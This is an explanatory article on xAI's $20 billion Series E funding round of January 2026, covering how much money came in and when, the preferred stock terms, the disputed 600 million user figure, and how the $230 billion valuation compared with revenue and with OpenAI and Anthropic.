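# xAI's $20 billion Series E funding round of January 2026

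## What are xAI and a Series E round?

xAI is an artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. It makes the chatbot Grok, and since March 2025 it has owned the social network X, formerly Twitter. On 6 January 2026 the company announced that it had raised $20 billion by selling new shares to investors, against a target of $15 billion. It called the sale a Series E round, because private companies label their successive share sales with letters and this was the fifth. In the announcement xAI (2026) named eight of the investors but gave neither the price of a share nor a value for the company.

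xAI had no duty to disclose the round's terms. Private companies, whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange, need not disclose their finances to the public, as Ortutay (2025) noted in *Elon Musk sells X to his own xAI for $33 billion*. Many of the terms became public only because SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and then prepared its own stock market listing. A company that offers shares to the American public has to file a prospectus with the regulator. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 3 June, lists what xAI's shareholders had paid and what rights they had received in return.

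The company was called xAI at the time of the round and has changed its name twice since. Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported the first change, to SpaceXAI, in July. In October Musk agreed to a user's suggestion of SpaceXSI, after President Trump had pressed for "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). The company took that name the same month.

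### From a Nevada filing to the merger with X

Musk and Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023. That same month, Musk joined researchers and executives in calling for a pause in the training of powerful AI models. The company launched publicly on 12 July with a website that stated its mission, to "understand the true nature of the universe", and listed a team of 12 men, including Musk. Most had worked at Google or its AI laboratory DeepMind. In April, months before the company had a product, the Financial Times had reported that Musk was sounding out investors in Tesla and SpaceX about funding an AI startup and had already acquired thousands of processors from the chip designer Nvidia, according to *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023).

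xAI introduced its product, Grok, on 3 November 2023. Grok is a large language model, a program that learns from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions in ordinary language. xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) described this version as very early and the best the company could do with two months of training. It described Grok's real-time knowledge of the world through X as its unique advantage. X was then a separate company, though Musk also controlled it.

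xAI and X were separate companies until 28 March 2025, when xAI acquired X. X's owners received shares in a new parent company, X.AI Holdings, rather than cash. They got 2.776 new shares for each old one, while xAI's shareholders exchanged theirs one for one. Musk announced that the deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, which was $45 billion for the business less $12 billion of debt. At those valuations, xAI's shareholders received about 71% of the combined company.

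These valuations are weak evidence of what the companies were worth, because Musk was on both sides of the deal and no independent buyer and seller negotiated the price. Bensinger, in *Musk's social media firm X bought by his AI company*, quoted the analyst Gil Luria, who thought it was no coincidence that $45 billion was $1 billion more than the price of Twitter in 2022. An anonymous xAI investor told Bensinger that Musk had not sought investors' approval. The overlap in ownership may have reduced any objections. Prince Alwaleed bin Talal of Saudi Arabia said that he had asked for the merger and that his companies were the second-largest investors in both X and xAI.

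Anyone who bought xAI shares after March 2025 was buying a stake in a social network, with its advertising business and its debts, as well as in Grok.

### Why training takes so much capital

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters. xAI's first prototype had 33 billion of them. To train a model, engineers run text through it, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce that error, then repeat the process an enormous number of times. Each adjustment is simple arithmetic, but the number of adjustments makes training expensive.

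Most of that arithmetic runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed these chips to draw images on screens, which requires many small calculations at the same time, as does training a model. In 2023 xAI wrote about synchronizing computations across tens of thousands of GPUs for months, and compared a training run to a freight train that a single derailed car can drag off the tracks. Chips fail often at that scale, so the company also has to build systems that catch each failure before it ruins the run. The chips also need fast networks between them, storage, buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity.

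A developer has to pay for nearly all of this before the model earns anything, and answering users' questions then takes more chips. SpaceX's AI segment, which covers xAI and X, reported revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025 and capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment, of $12.7 billion. That is almost four dollars of investment for each dollar of revenue, before wages, power bills or interest. Revenue could not have covered this spending, so the money had to come from investors or lenders.

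Companies with several generations of chips often state their computing capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 data center GPUs that would do the same work. For example, if a newer chip does the work of two and a half H100s, a data center with 400,000 of the newer chips has one million H100 equivalents.

Converting chips to H100 equivalents is inexact because the result depends on the kind of work measured. A newer chip may improve on the H100 far more in low-precision arithmetic, which is good enough for much of AI, than in the speed at which it reads from memory. When xAI announced the Series E, it said it had ended 2025 with over one million H100 equivalents at Colossus I and II, its data centers in the Memphis area. It did not publish the conversion rate, so the figure is its own estimate, and the number of physical chips could be well under a million.

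### How a company sells shares in lettered rounds

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024) defines a funding round as a company raising money from investors on the same or similar terms within a specific period. A young company usually starts with a small seed round, then raises a Series A, a Series B and so on. The share price generally rises from one series to the next, and xAI's rose from $1.00 in its Series A to $75.46 in its Series E.

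Each round puts a value on the company, stated as either a pre-money or a post-money valuation. Silicon Legal's *Equity Financing Reference Sheet* (2025) defines the pre-money valuation as the company's value before the new investment, and the post-money valuation as that value plus the new funds. Suppose a company's founders own all 80 of its shares, and they and new investors agree that each share is worth $1. The pre-money valuation is $80. The investors then pay $20 for 20 newly created shares, which brings the company to 100 shares and a post-money valuation of $100. The founders' stake has fallen from 100% to 80%, which investors call dilution, but their shares are still worth $80 at the agreed price.

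In this example, the new investors have paid only $20. The other $80 is inferred from the price they paid for a fifth of the company. It also matters whether a quoted valuation is pre-money or post-money. If the $100 had been the pre-money figure, the same $20 would have bought one sixth of the company instead of one fifth.

Lawyers normally count shares on a "fully diluted" basis, which treats all stock options, warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) and convertible securities as if they had already become ordinary shares. Including them raises the valuation at any given share price.

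### What preferred stock gives its owner

Founders and employees mostly hold common stock, the basic form of ownership, which is paid last if the company fails. Investors in lettered rounds usually buy preferred stock. If the company is sold, or closes and sells its assets, preferred shareholders receive a set amount, called the liquidation preference, before common shareholders receive anything. Preferred stock can also convert into common stock, which its owner will want when the company has done well.

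xAI's preferred stock followed this pattern. According to SpaceX, a holder was entitled to the greater of two sums: the original price of the share, plus any dividends that the board had declared but not yet paid, or whatever the share would have fetched as common stock. For a Series E share the original price was $75.46.

In an invented company with no debts, new investors paid $20 for 20 preferred shares, and the founders hold 80 common shares. Someone then buys the whole company.

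| Sale price of the company | Investors' preference pays | Investors' 20% as common stock pays | Investors take | Founders receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $15 | $3 | $15 | $0 |
| $50 | $20 | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| $100 | $20 | $20 | $20 | $80 |
| $200 | $20 | $40 | $40 | $160 |

If the company sells for less than $100, the post-money valuation, the preference shifts losses from the investors to the founders. Above $100, the investors do just as well as if they had bought common stock. The preference doesn't guarantee that investors get all their money back. If the company sells for $15, they still lose a quarter of it.

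Some investors get a more generous version. WilmerHale's *Financing Terms & Structures* calls preferred stock "participating" when its holders first get their money back and then also share in what remains. In a $50 sale, these investors would get $20 plus a fifth of the remaining $30, or $26 in total. xAI's investors did not have this right on a sale, because everything left after the company paid the preferences would go to the common shareholders.

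The preference is one reason a post-money valuation can overstate a company's worth. The calculation multiplies the price of the newest preferred shares by the total number of shares, including common shares that lack the preference. Preferred stock usually sells at a premium to common stock, according to the SEC, so the common shares are generally worth somewhat less than the calculation implies. The gap grows as a sale of the company at a low price seems more likely.

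Series E shares carried modest other rights. Holders would receive a dividend of $3.77 a share each year, about 5% of the purchase price, before common shareholders received any, but only if the board declared one. Skipped dividends did not accumulate, and by the end of 2025 xAI had never declared a dividend on its preferred stock. Each Series E share carried one vote, compared with ten for each Series A share. The stock would convert into common stock automatically if xAI listed on a stock exchange in an offering that met set criteria, or if enough preferred shareholders agreed. Buyers in January 2026 were mainly counting on the shares to rise in value, with some protection if they did not.

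### Shares or loans to pay for chips

Selling shares raises equity, which the company never has to pay back. The alternative is debt, which it must repay by an agreed date, typically with interest. When a company fails, its lenders have first claim on what is left, followed by preferred shareholders and then common shareholders.

The choice matters more for a company that buys chips, because chips lose value quickly as better ones appear. For example, a company might borrow $100 for three years at 10% interest and spend it on chips that lose $25 of their value each year. It owes the lender $10 a year in interest whether or not customers pay for its models. After three years it must repay the full $100, and the chips are worth $25. If the models have earned plenty by then, the company repays the loan and its existing owners keep all the remaining profit. If the models have earned little, the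 company may be unable to repay, and the lender can seize the chips or push the company into bankruptcy.

If the company had sold $100 of new shares instead, three bad years would not cause such a crisis. The shareholders would own part of a less valuable company. Selling shares is costly if the company does well, because the new shareholders keep their portion of the profits for as long as they hold the shares, long after a lender would have been repaid with interest.

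In practice, companies use both equity and debt. Lenders get paid before shareholders, so shareholders' equity absorbs losses first. A company that has just sold a large block of shares can therefore usually borrow more, and on better terms, than before.

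## What did xAI announce, and how much money came in when?

On 6 January 2026 xAI described the Series E as a completed $20 billion round, but the money came in over a longer period. The company had issued $13.5 billion of the shares by the end of 2025 and about $5.9 billion more by early February, according to the SpaceX prospectus published months later. In January the public had only xAI's announcement and several press reports, two of which Musk had denied.

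### Press reports and Musk's denials

On 19 September 2025, CNBC reported that xAI was raising $10 billion at a valuation of $200 billion. Within hours Musk wrote on X, "Fake news. xAI is not raising any capital right now", according to Wealth Professional's *Musk denies xAI's $10 billion fundraising claim*. The same day, a person familiar with the deal gave an account similar to CNBC's in Bloomberg's *Musk's XAI Raises $10 Billion at $200 Billion Valuation* (2025), and named the Qatar Investment Authority and Prince Alwaleed's Kingdom Holding among the investors. A second person told Bloomberg that xAI also wanted to borrow $3.5 billion for data centers as part of the round, so people close to the company were already using "round" to mean both shares and loans.

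In November CNBC raised its figure to $15 billion, which it described as the earlier $10 billion plus another $5 billion, and called the deal a Series E. Musk called this report "false" on 13 November, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk says report on xAI's $15 billion fundraise is 'false'* (2025). When Reuters asked xAI for comment, it received what looked like an automated reply reading "Legacy Media Lies".

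Five days later Birchall, the head of Musk's family office, outlined the terms to investors. The Wall Street Journal reported them that night as $15 billion in new equity at a valuation of $230 billion, according to Republic World's *Musk’s xAI In Advanced Talks To Raise $15 Billion At $230 Billion* (2025). On 25 November CNBC reported that the allocation of shares among investors would end that day and the round would close on 19 December, a timetable reprinted in Newsio's *Musk’s xAI to close $15 billion funding round in December* (2025).

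Musk's November denial is hard to defend. Within a week, Birchall was presenting a $15 billion deal to investors, and xAI later gave $15 billion as its target. Musk may have objected to a detail, such as that xAI had not yet signed the deal, but he did not say so.

The September denial is harder to judge, because "right now" could have been true on the day. SpaceX gives the number of Series E shares at the end of 2025 but not the dates on which xAI sold them. Its share table does help explain what became of the $10 billion round. According to SpaceX, xAI issued only two new series of preferred stock in 2025, Series D and Series E. Series D came to about $6.4 billion in total, at $36.56 a share, so a sale of more than $10 billion must have become part of Series E if it went ahead as preferred stock. This fits CNBC's account of a $10 billion deal that grew by $5 billion. The reports from September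 onwards most likely describe a single round that kept getting bigger.

### What xAI announced and what it left out

In its announcement of 6 January, xAI named six financial investors: Valor Equity Partners, StepStone Group, Fidelity Management & Research, Baron Capital Group, the Qatar Investment Authority and MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi. It listed Nvidia and the investment arm of Cisco, which makes networking equipment, as strategic investors. It also mentioned "other key partners", so the list was incomplete.

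The rest of the announcement mostly described xAI's Grok 4 models, an image and video generator, and a voice assistant that also runs in Tesla cars. The company said it was training Grok 5 and planned to spend the new money on infrastructure, products and research, but it gave no amount for any of them.

xAI did not disclose what each investor had paid or how much of the $20 billion was debt, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026) pointed out. Bloomberg had reported earlier that Nvidia planned to invest up to $2 billion, but xAI's announcement did not confirm this. Nor did the company give a valuation, so journalists had to use the one from November. Asking xAI did not help. Srivastava (2026), in *Musk’s xAI raises $20 billion in upsized Series E funding round*, reported that the company answered an email about its own announcement with "Legacy Media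 Lies".

xAI also gave no dates for the payments. In large rounds, months can pass between the announcement and the last payment. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced a $40 billion round in March 2025. SoftBank reportedly supplied $22.5 billion of it only at the end of December, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI raises $20B funding round backed by Nvidia and Cisco* (2026). More than half of that round therefore arrived about nine months after the announcement. A reader of xAI's statement could not tell whether its $20 billion was already in the bank or was partly a set of promises.

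### Was the $20 billion shares or debt?

How much xAI would owe depends on how much of the $20 billion was borrowed. If half had been loans at 12.5% interest, the rate xAI was paying on notes it had sold in June 2025, the company would have owed $1.25 billion a year in interest and eventually had to repay the $10 billion. xAI did not have to pay interest on preferred stock or repay the money raised from it.

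The evidence strongly suggests that xAI raised the money by selling preferred stock. According to SpaceX, xAI had 265.0 million authorized shares of Series E preferred stock at the end of 2025, meaning that its articles, the company's founding legal document, allowed it to issue up to that many. At $75.46 each, those shares would raise $19,997 million, almost exactly the full $20 billion, without any debt.

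A company can authorize more shares than it sells, so this number alone does not prove that investors bought $20 billion of stock. But in earlier rounds, xAI authorized roughly the number of shares it expected to sell. It issued all 584.9 million authorized Series B shares, all 277.1 million Series C shares, and all but 0.2 million of the Series D shares. The only large unused authorization was for Series A-1, which existed so that Series A shares could convert into it.

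Sullivan & Cromwell, the law firm that advised xAI, also described the deal as equity in a notice published the day after the announcement, *S&C Advises xAI in Latest $20 Billion Equity Financing* (2026). A law firm is unlikely to use "equity" loosely for a deal it helped to draft. The Wall Street Journal had also used the phrase "fresh equity" in November.

The best evidence of the round's makeup is the number of shares xAI later issued, which accounts for $19.4 billion of the $20 billion and leaves at most $0.6 billion for anything else. xAI also raised debt in the same months, including through chip leases with Valor, but SpaceX records that debt separately and it is not part of the $20 billion.

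### When the money came in

On 31 December 2025, investors held 179.2 million Series E shares with a total liquidation preference of $13.523 billion, about 68% of the announced $20 billion. None of these shares existed a year earlier. CNBC reported an expected closing date of 19 December, which suggests that xAI issued many of them in the last two weeks of the year, though it may have issued some earlier.

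The year-end total was $1.5 billion below the original $15 billion target. Investors may have committed to more by then, but the value of the shares issued passed the target only in January.

SpaceX's accounts for the first quarter of 2026, which include xAI, show that the group issued 78 million preferred shares for $5.869 billion. SpaceX does not name the series in that line, but two calculations indicate that these were Series E shares and that xAI issued them before it merged with SpaceX on 2 February.

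The price matches, since $5,869 million buys 77.8 million shares at $75.46 each, which rounds to 78 million. Series D shares had cost less than half as much. SpaceX had its own preferred stock, including one series originally priced at $77.46, but the number of those shares fell slightly during the quarter.

The share count in the merger also matches. xAI had 1,911 million preferred shares of all series at the end of 2025, and 1,987 million converted into SpaceX stock in the merger. The increase of 76 million equals the 78 million new shares minus about 2 million preferred shares that the group bought back during the quarter. The new shares must therefore have been issued by 2 February, when xAI's preferred stock ceased to exist.

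The two batches total 257 million shares and $19.4 billion. The accounts do not show how much of the January batch was issued before the announcement on 6 January, so xAI had issued between $13.5 billion and $19.4 billion of Series E stock by that day. "Completed" was a fair description if xAI was counting signed commitments, but some of the shares may not yet have been issued.

About 8 million authorized shares, worth $0.6 billion, remain unexplained. One or more buyers may have dropped out, or may still have been waiting to complete their purchases when SpaceX took over. xAI may also have rounded up.

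### Is Tesla's $2 billion part of the $20 billion?

In January 2026 Tesla agreed to buy $2 billion of Series E shares, subject to regulatory approval. SpaceX bought xAI before the regulatory waiting period ended, and Tesla's right to xAI shares became a right to SpaceX common stock. SpaceX issued 3.8 million shares to Tesla on 12 March, counted before its five-for-one stock split in May. Tesla therefore never owned Series E stock, and its $2 billion is not part of the $5.9 billion that the group received for preferred shares that quarter.

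| Date | Shares issued | Number | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 31 December 2025 | xAI Series E | 179.2 million | $13.5 billion |
| 1 January to 2 February 2026 | xAI preferred stock, almost certainly Series E | 78 million | $5.9 billion |
| 12 March 2026 | SpaceX common stock, to Tesla | 3.8 million | $2.0 billion |

xAI could still have been counting on Tesla's money when it announced $20 billion. But Tesla's purchase would have required 26.5 million Series E shares, and after the sales to other investors only about 8 million of the authorized shares were left. xAI amended its articles several times up to 30 January, so it may have raised the limit. Even so, the other investors supplied $19.4 billion by themselves, which leaves room for at most $0.6 billion of Tesla's money within the $20 billion. Nearly all of it, and probably all, came on top. With Tesla included, the total was $21.4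 billion.

SpaceX's cash flow statement is consistent with these figures. In the first quarter the group received $8.3 billion in cash from issuing shares, after costs. The January preferred stock and Tesla's purchase account for $7.9 billion of that, and the rest could have come from other share sales.

### Did X and Grok have 600 million monthly users?

xAI said in the announcement that it reached about 600 million monthly active users across the X and Grok apps, but it did not explain how it had counted them. That is 15% higher than the figure in SpaceX's prospectus, according to which X and Grok together had about 520 million monthly active users on 31 December 2025, six days before the announcement.

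SpaceX counts people with a registered account who used X or Grok at least once in the previous 30 days, on the web or in a mobile app. It compares sign-ins to try to avoid double-counting people who use both, and it calls the result an estimate. The count is much higher, about 1.3 billion, when SpaceX includes accounts active at any time in the previous twelve months.

Different counting methods could therefore explain the gap. xAI may have included visitors without an account, or it may have added the users of the two services without removing the overlap. About 89 million of the 520 million used Grok's features, and counting them twice would give 609 million. This is only a guess at the method.

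xAI may also have reused an old number. When SpaceX published its first prospectus in May 2026, Social Media Today noted that X had been claiming 600 million monthly users for two years. If that figure was once for X alone, it is odd that X and Grok together had the same number in January 2026. SpaceX's count had risen to 550 million by the end of March, still 50 million lower.

SpaceX's figure deserves more trust because the company published its definition, and because American law holds a company to a stricter standard of liability to investors for false statements in a prospectus than for those in a post on its website. Large investors in a private round can usually ask for internal figures, so xAI's number may have misled the public more than the people who bought the shares.

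Neither total measures Grok's own audience. In December, 89 million people used Grok's features, including people who used Grok inside X. They were about 17% of the combined users. The number rose to 117 million in March. Social Media Today counted 6.3 million paying subscribers in the prospectus, 4.4 million for X's premium plans and 1.9 million for Grok's.

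## What did the $230 billion valuation mean, and how did it grow so fast?

The $230 billion was almost certainly a pre-money valuation, the value investors put on xAI before adding their $20 billion. It is the Series E price of $75.46 per share multiplied by the number of existing shares, including options and similar rights. That price was about double the price in xAI's previous round. The combined revenue of xAI and X grew by about a fifth over 2025.

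### Pre-money or post-money?

According to Republic World, the Wall Street Journal could not tell whether the $230 billion valuation Birchall gave investors on 18 November 2025 included the new money. A week later, CNBC's sources called it a pre-money valuation, in a report that Newsio reprinted. TMTPost's *Musk's xAI Said to Secure $15 Billion Funding in December* also called it pre-money, but it was relaying CNBC's report, so it is not independent evidence.

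The January coverage did not settle whether $230 billion was xAI's valuation before or after the new investment. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI closes 20 billion dollar funding round* reported that the final valuation had probably passed $230 billion. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, lists the round at $230 billion without specifying which valuation it means.

The number of xAI shares is a better test of whether $230 billion was the post-money valuation. If it was, then at $75.46 a share, xAI had at most 3,048 million shares after the round, including the new Series E shares and all options. SpaceX's accounts of the February merger show that it had more.

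| xAI shares at the merger | Millions |
|---|---|
| Exchanged for 443.4 million SpaceX shares, at 0.1433 each | 3,094 |
| Bought for $2.9 billion in cash, at $75.46 each | 39 |
| Series D shares that SpaceX already held | 55 |
| Total | 3,188 |

These shares alone were worth $241 billion at the Series E price, before counting unexercised options or stock that employees had yet to earn. That is more than a post-money valuation of $230 billion. A post-money valuation of $250 billion implies 3,313 million shares, which leaves about 125 million for options and unearned stock, a plausible number for a company of this size. xAI may have issued some shares between the round and the merger, including about 35 million owed to Musk under a pay award, but it would have had to issue many more to explain the difference.

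Reuters reported that xAI was valued at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion in their merger, according to Sacra. xAI's figure equals the $230 billion valuation plus the $20 billion raised, which suggests that the merger carried over the round's post-money valuation. The terms support this inference, since SpaceX offered xAI's staff $75.46 a share in cash, exactly the Series E price.

Musk's pay award supports the same conclusion. xAI had promised him stock worth 1% of the company each time its valuation passed a milestone, starting at $213 billion. After the merger, SpaceX multiplied every milestone by five and cut the reward to 0.20% of the combined company. Both changes treat xAI as one fifth of the combined company, which matches its $250 billion share of the $1.25 trillion total.

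The merger price does not independently confirm the round's valuation, because SpaceX, which Musk also controlled, reused a price that investors had agreed to a few weeks earlier.

The share price also helps explain the $200 billion valuation that Bloomberg reported in September. At that valuation, with the same number of existing shares, each share would have been priced at about $66. xAI never issued preferred stock at that price, and every Series E share had the same original price of $75.46. If the September investors did buy, they either paid more than the reported valuation implied or bought on terms that changed before they received any shares.

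### Share prices from Series A to Series E

xAI's first round was small by later standards. In December 2023 the company filed to raise $1 billion from equity investors and had already collected nearly $135 million, as Wagner (2023), in *Elon Musk seeks to raise $1 billion for xAI*, reported. The amount matches the Series A, in which xAI issued 1,000 million shares at $1.00.

| Round | Date | Price per share | Money raised | Price compared with previous round |
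|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | From late 2023 | $1.00 | $1.0 billion | – |
| Series B | May 2024 | $11.97 | $7.0 billion | 12.0 times |
| Series C | December 2024 | $21.65 | $6.0 billion | 1.8 times |
| Series D | 2025, after March | $36.56 | $6.4 billion | 1.7 times |
| Series E | Late 2025 to early 2026 | $75.46 | $19.4 billion of the announced $20 billion | 2.1 times |

The amounts in the table are the number of shares issued multiplied by their original price. Some of those shares went to Musk's other companies. X held 250 million of the Series A shares, a quarter of the total, and SpaceX held $2.0 billion of the Series D, so outside investors bought less than the full amount in those two rounds.

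The amounts also differ a little from press reports. xAI announced the Series B as a $6 billion round but issued $7.0 billion in shares, so it probably kept selling them after the announcement. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Elon Musk’s xAI raises $20 billion* (2026) gave a total of more than $42 billion, citing PitchBook, which tracks private fundraising. But the five rounds add up to $40.4 billion even if the Series E counts as a full $20 billion. PitchBook may have included some of xAI's borrowing.

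The largest jump in price came between Series A and Series B, when xAI went from a new company with an early chatbot to a serious competitor for chips and researchers, but Series A buyers had put in only $1 billion. The rise from Series D to Series E is more striking because the price went up 106% in at most nine months, the biggest increase since Series B, and xAI sold about three times as much stock at the new price as at the old one.

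Series C shares bought in December 2024 were worth about three and a half times their purchase price a year later, on paper. The shares weren't traded on a stock exchange, so the gain depended on the next investors agreeing to the higher price.

### How much of the growth came from X?

Quartz noted that the $230 billion valuation was more than double the $113 billion Musk announced when xAI bought X in March 2025. That is the right comparison because both figures include X. Measuring growth from the $80 billion at which Musk valued xAI alone would count the purchase of X as growth.

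A company gets larger when it issues shares to buy a business or sells them for cash, but that does not by itself make the existing shares more valuable. The increase from $80 billion to $250 billion breaks down as follows.

| Source of value | Billions |
|---|---|
| xAI alone, March 2025 | $80 |
| X, bought with new shares | $33 |
| Series D money | $6 |
| Higher price for existing shares | $111 |
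| Pre-money valuation of the Series E | $230 |
| Series E money | $20 |
| Post-money valuation | $250 |

About a fifth of the $170 billion increase came from adding X, and slightly less from new cash. The remaining 65% came from investors valuing existing shares more highly.

Nearly all of that rise came after the Series D. At the share count implied by the Series E, the Series D price of $36.56 a share valued the company at about $111 billion, including the new money, slightly below the $113 billion from March. The Series D buyers seem to have accepted Musk's valuation of the merged company, and the share price then doubled in the next round.

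X's contribution may have been smaller than $33 billion, because X owned 250 million Series A shares of xAI that would have been worth $9.1 billion at the Series D price. If Musk's valuation of X included those shares, more than a quarter of what xAI bought was its own stock. His announced figures don't show whether it did.

Revenue growth explains little of the doubling in valuation. In March 2025, xAI and X were valued at $113 billion, 43 times their 2024 revenue of $2.6 billion. By the end of the year, the $230 billion valuation was 72 times the 2025 revenue of $3.2 billion. If investors had still been paying 43 times revenue, the company would have been worth about $138 billion. The other $92 billion came from investors paying more for each dollar of revenue.

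### Seventy-two times revenue

When a company has no profits, investors often divide its value by its annual revenue. The result, called a revenue multiple, is a rough guide to how much growth buyers expect. It leaves out costs and debts, so two companies with the same multiple can be in very different financial condition.

xAI's valuation was 72 times revenue pre-money and 78 times post-money. Both multiples use the revenue of SpaceX's AI segment, which includes all of X, and X brought in most of that revenue. The segment already had $3.0 billion in revenue in 2023, when xAI had a product on sale for only the last two months of the year. By 2025, after several generations of Grok, the segment's revenue had grown 8%.

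Within that small overall change, X's advertising revenue shrank while the segment's other revenue grew. In the first quarter of 2026, advertising brought in $343 million, down 23% from a year earlier. The rest of the segment, which SpaceX calls AI solutions and infrastructure, brought in $475 million, up 67%. At that quarterly rate, it would bring in $1.9 billion a year, and the $230 billion valuation is 121 times that.

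Not all of the $1.9 billion is from Grok. Sacra reports that X's subscriptions reached $1 billion in annualized revenue in February 2026. It estimates that xAI, excluding X's advertising, had annualized revenue of roughly $500 million at the end of 2025. The two figures are consistent only if the $500 million also excludes most of X's subscription revenue, and Sacra doesn't make clear whether it does. If it does, and X was still worth the $33 billion it was valued at in March 2025, investors valued the AI business at $197 billion, almost 400 times its annualized revenue.

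A multiple of 72 times revenue is extreme, though an estimate of such a young business should not carry too much weight. Investors would not pay that multiple for a social network with falling advertising sales, so the price was a bet on the AI business, which was still tiny.

Shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, the best-known independent AI developers, sold at much lower multiples of revenue that autumn. OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of existing shares in October 2025 at a valuation of $500 billion, according to Newsio. The company received no new money, so its pre-money and post-money valuations were the same. Anthropic raised $13 billion in September at a post-money valuation of $183 billion. OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was about $13 billion, and Anthropic said in August that its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year.

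| Company | Value after the sale | Annual revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, with X | $250 billion | $3.2 billion | 78 |
| OpenAI | $500 billion | about $13 billion | about 38 |
| Anthropic | $183 billion | more than $5 billion | under 37 |

The revenue figures for xAI and OpenAI cover the calendar year, while Anthropic's is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, which gives a higher figure for a fast-growing company. Annualizing xAI's recent revenue in a similar way makes almost no difference, because its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 works out to $3.3 billion a year.

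xAI therefore cost about twice as much per dollar of revenue as either rival. A company can deserve a higher multiple if it is growing faster, but here the growth ran the other way. Anthropic's annual rate had risen about fivefold since the start of 2025, while revenue at xAI and X rose 22% over the year.

The three companies had a combined private market value of nearly $1 trillion, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald. Based on the figures in the table, xAI accounted for more than a quarter of that value and about 15% of the revenue.

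### Why investors might have paid it

The most concrete argument for the valuation was xAI's computing capacity. According to The Decoder, xAI said it ran the world's largest AI supercomputers, with the equivalent of more than one million H100 GPUs. Its first Colossus machine had come online only in September 2024. If limited access to chips and power was holding AI developers back, xAI's ability to build this fast was something its rivals wanted, regardless of its current sales.

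But a buyer could have bought the equipment for much less than $230 billion. The AI segment's capital expenditure from 2023 to 2025 was $18.8 billion, about a twelfth of the valuation, and leased chips add only some billions more. To justify the price on computing capacity, an investor had to believe that xAI's speed in building data centers was worth many times the data centers themselves, or that xAI would use them to build far better models than it had yet shown.

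X gave xAI live data for Grok and a way to show new features to hundreds of millions of people without paying for advertising. Sacra cites more than one billion installs of X's apps.

Musk valued X at $45 billion before subtracting its debt, so X can explain at most a fifth of the $230 billion valuation. Adding the $18.8 billion spent on equipment and buildings brings the total to $64 billion, or 28%. The remaining $166 billion depended on what Grok might become.

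Musk's record probably contributed a lot to xAI's valuation. SpaceX sold its last series of preferred stock at $270 a share, and each of those shares converts into 50 of today's common shares, so the buyers paid the equivalent of $5.40 per common share. The price SpaceX used in the xAI merger was about 20 times that. People who had made that kind of return, or had watched others make it, had a reason to back Musk's next company before its revenue justified the price.

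X's record is less encouraging. SpaceX's accounts show a $3.8 billion write-down in the AI segment in 2023, the first full year after Musk bought the company, then called Twitter.

The wider market also helped. AI companies received nearly two-thirds of all venture capital in the first nine months of 2025, according to PitchBook figures in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald. Reuters had reported that OpenAI was considering a stock market listing at a $1 trillion valuation. An investor could see xAI at $230 billion as a cheaper way into the same industry, as long as xAI had a reasonable chance of catching up.

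For an investor in this round to earn 20% a year for five years, xAI would have to be worth $622 billion at the end. If a mature xAI traded at ten times its revenue, it would need revenue of $62 billion. That is 19 times the 2025 figure, or growth of about 81% a year. If xAI sold more shares in the meantime, it would need to grow even faster. A few technology companies have grown at such rates from a small base, and demand for AI was rising very quickly, so the price was not absurd. But xAI and X had not come close to that growth in 2025.

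### How far to trust the price

The Series E investors bought about 8% of xAI, and the price they paid set the value of the other 92%. On a stock exchange, people who think a company is overpriced can sell their shares or bet against it, which tends to pull the price down. In a private round, skeptics don't take part, and the most enthusiastic investors set the price.

Some of the buyers already owned shares, and a higher price made those holdings look more valuable. This weakens the usual assumption that a buyer wants the lowest possible price. It does not mean that they overpaid on purpose, because an investor gains nothing by paying too much for new shares unless someone else later pays more.

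The liquidation preference gave Series E buyers another reason to accept a high price. The preferences on all of xAI's preferred stock totaled roughly $40 billion. If the company had been sold for cash, the Series E investors would have recovered everything they paid as long as about $40 billion remained after xAI repaid its debts, even if the company's value had fallen by 84%.

If someone had bought xAI for $125 billion after debts, half the post-money valuation, Series E holders would still have received $75.46 a share, while common shareholders would have received about $34.

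The protection was worth less than this suggests, because it would end if xAI listed in a qualifying offering. Buyers who expected a listing would have paid little extra for the preference. It ended within weeks, when xAI's preferred stock became SpaceX common stock.

There is also some evidence that common stock could fetch the full price. In the merger, SpaceX paid current and former xAI staff $2.9 billion in cash, at $75.46 a share, for shares without the Series E preference. However, Musk controlled SpaceX, and the merger terms had fixed the price. A purchase by a buyer with no ties to him would be better evidence.

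Musk had a direct financial interest in the valuation. xAI granted his pay award on 26 November 2025, one day after the reported deadline for dividing the round among investors. The lowest milestone required a valuation of $213 billion, $17 billion less than investors had already been offered, and at least $2 billion raised from investors. xAI met it before the merger with SpaceX, almost certainly through the Series E, and Musk received stock worth about $2.7 billion at the merger price. SpaceX cancelled those shares in March 2026 and replaced the award with one that has much harder conditions.

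The award gave Musk a reason to insist on a valuation above $213 billion, but investors were free to refuse, and they bought more stock than xAI had first planned to sell. That demand was real, but it came from people who had chosen to invest with Musk, so it is weaker evidence of what a skeptical buyer would have paid.

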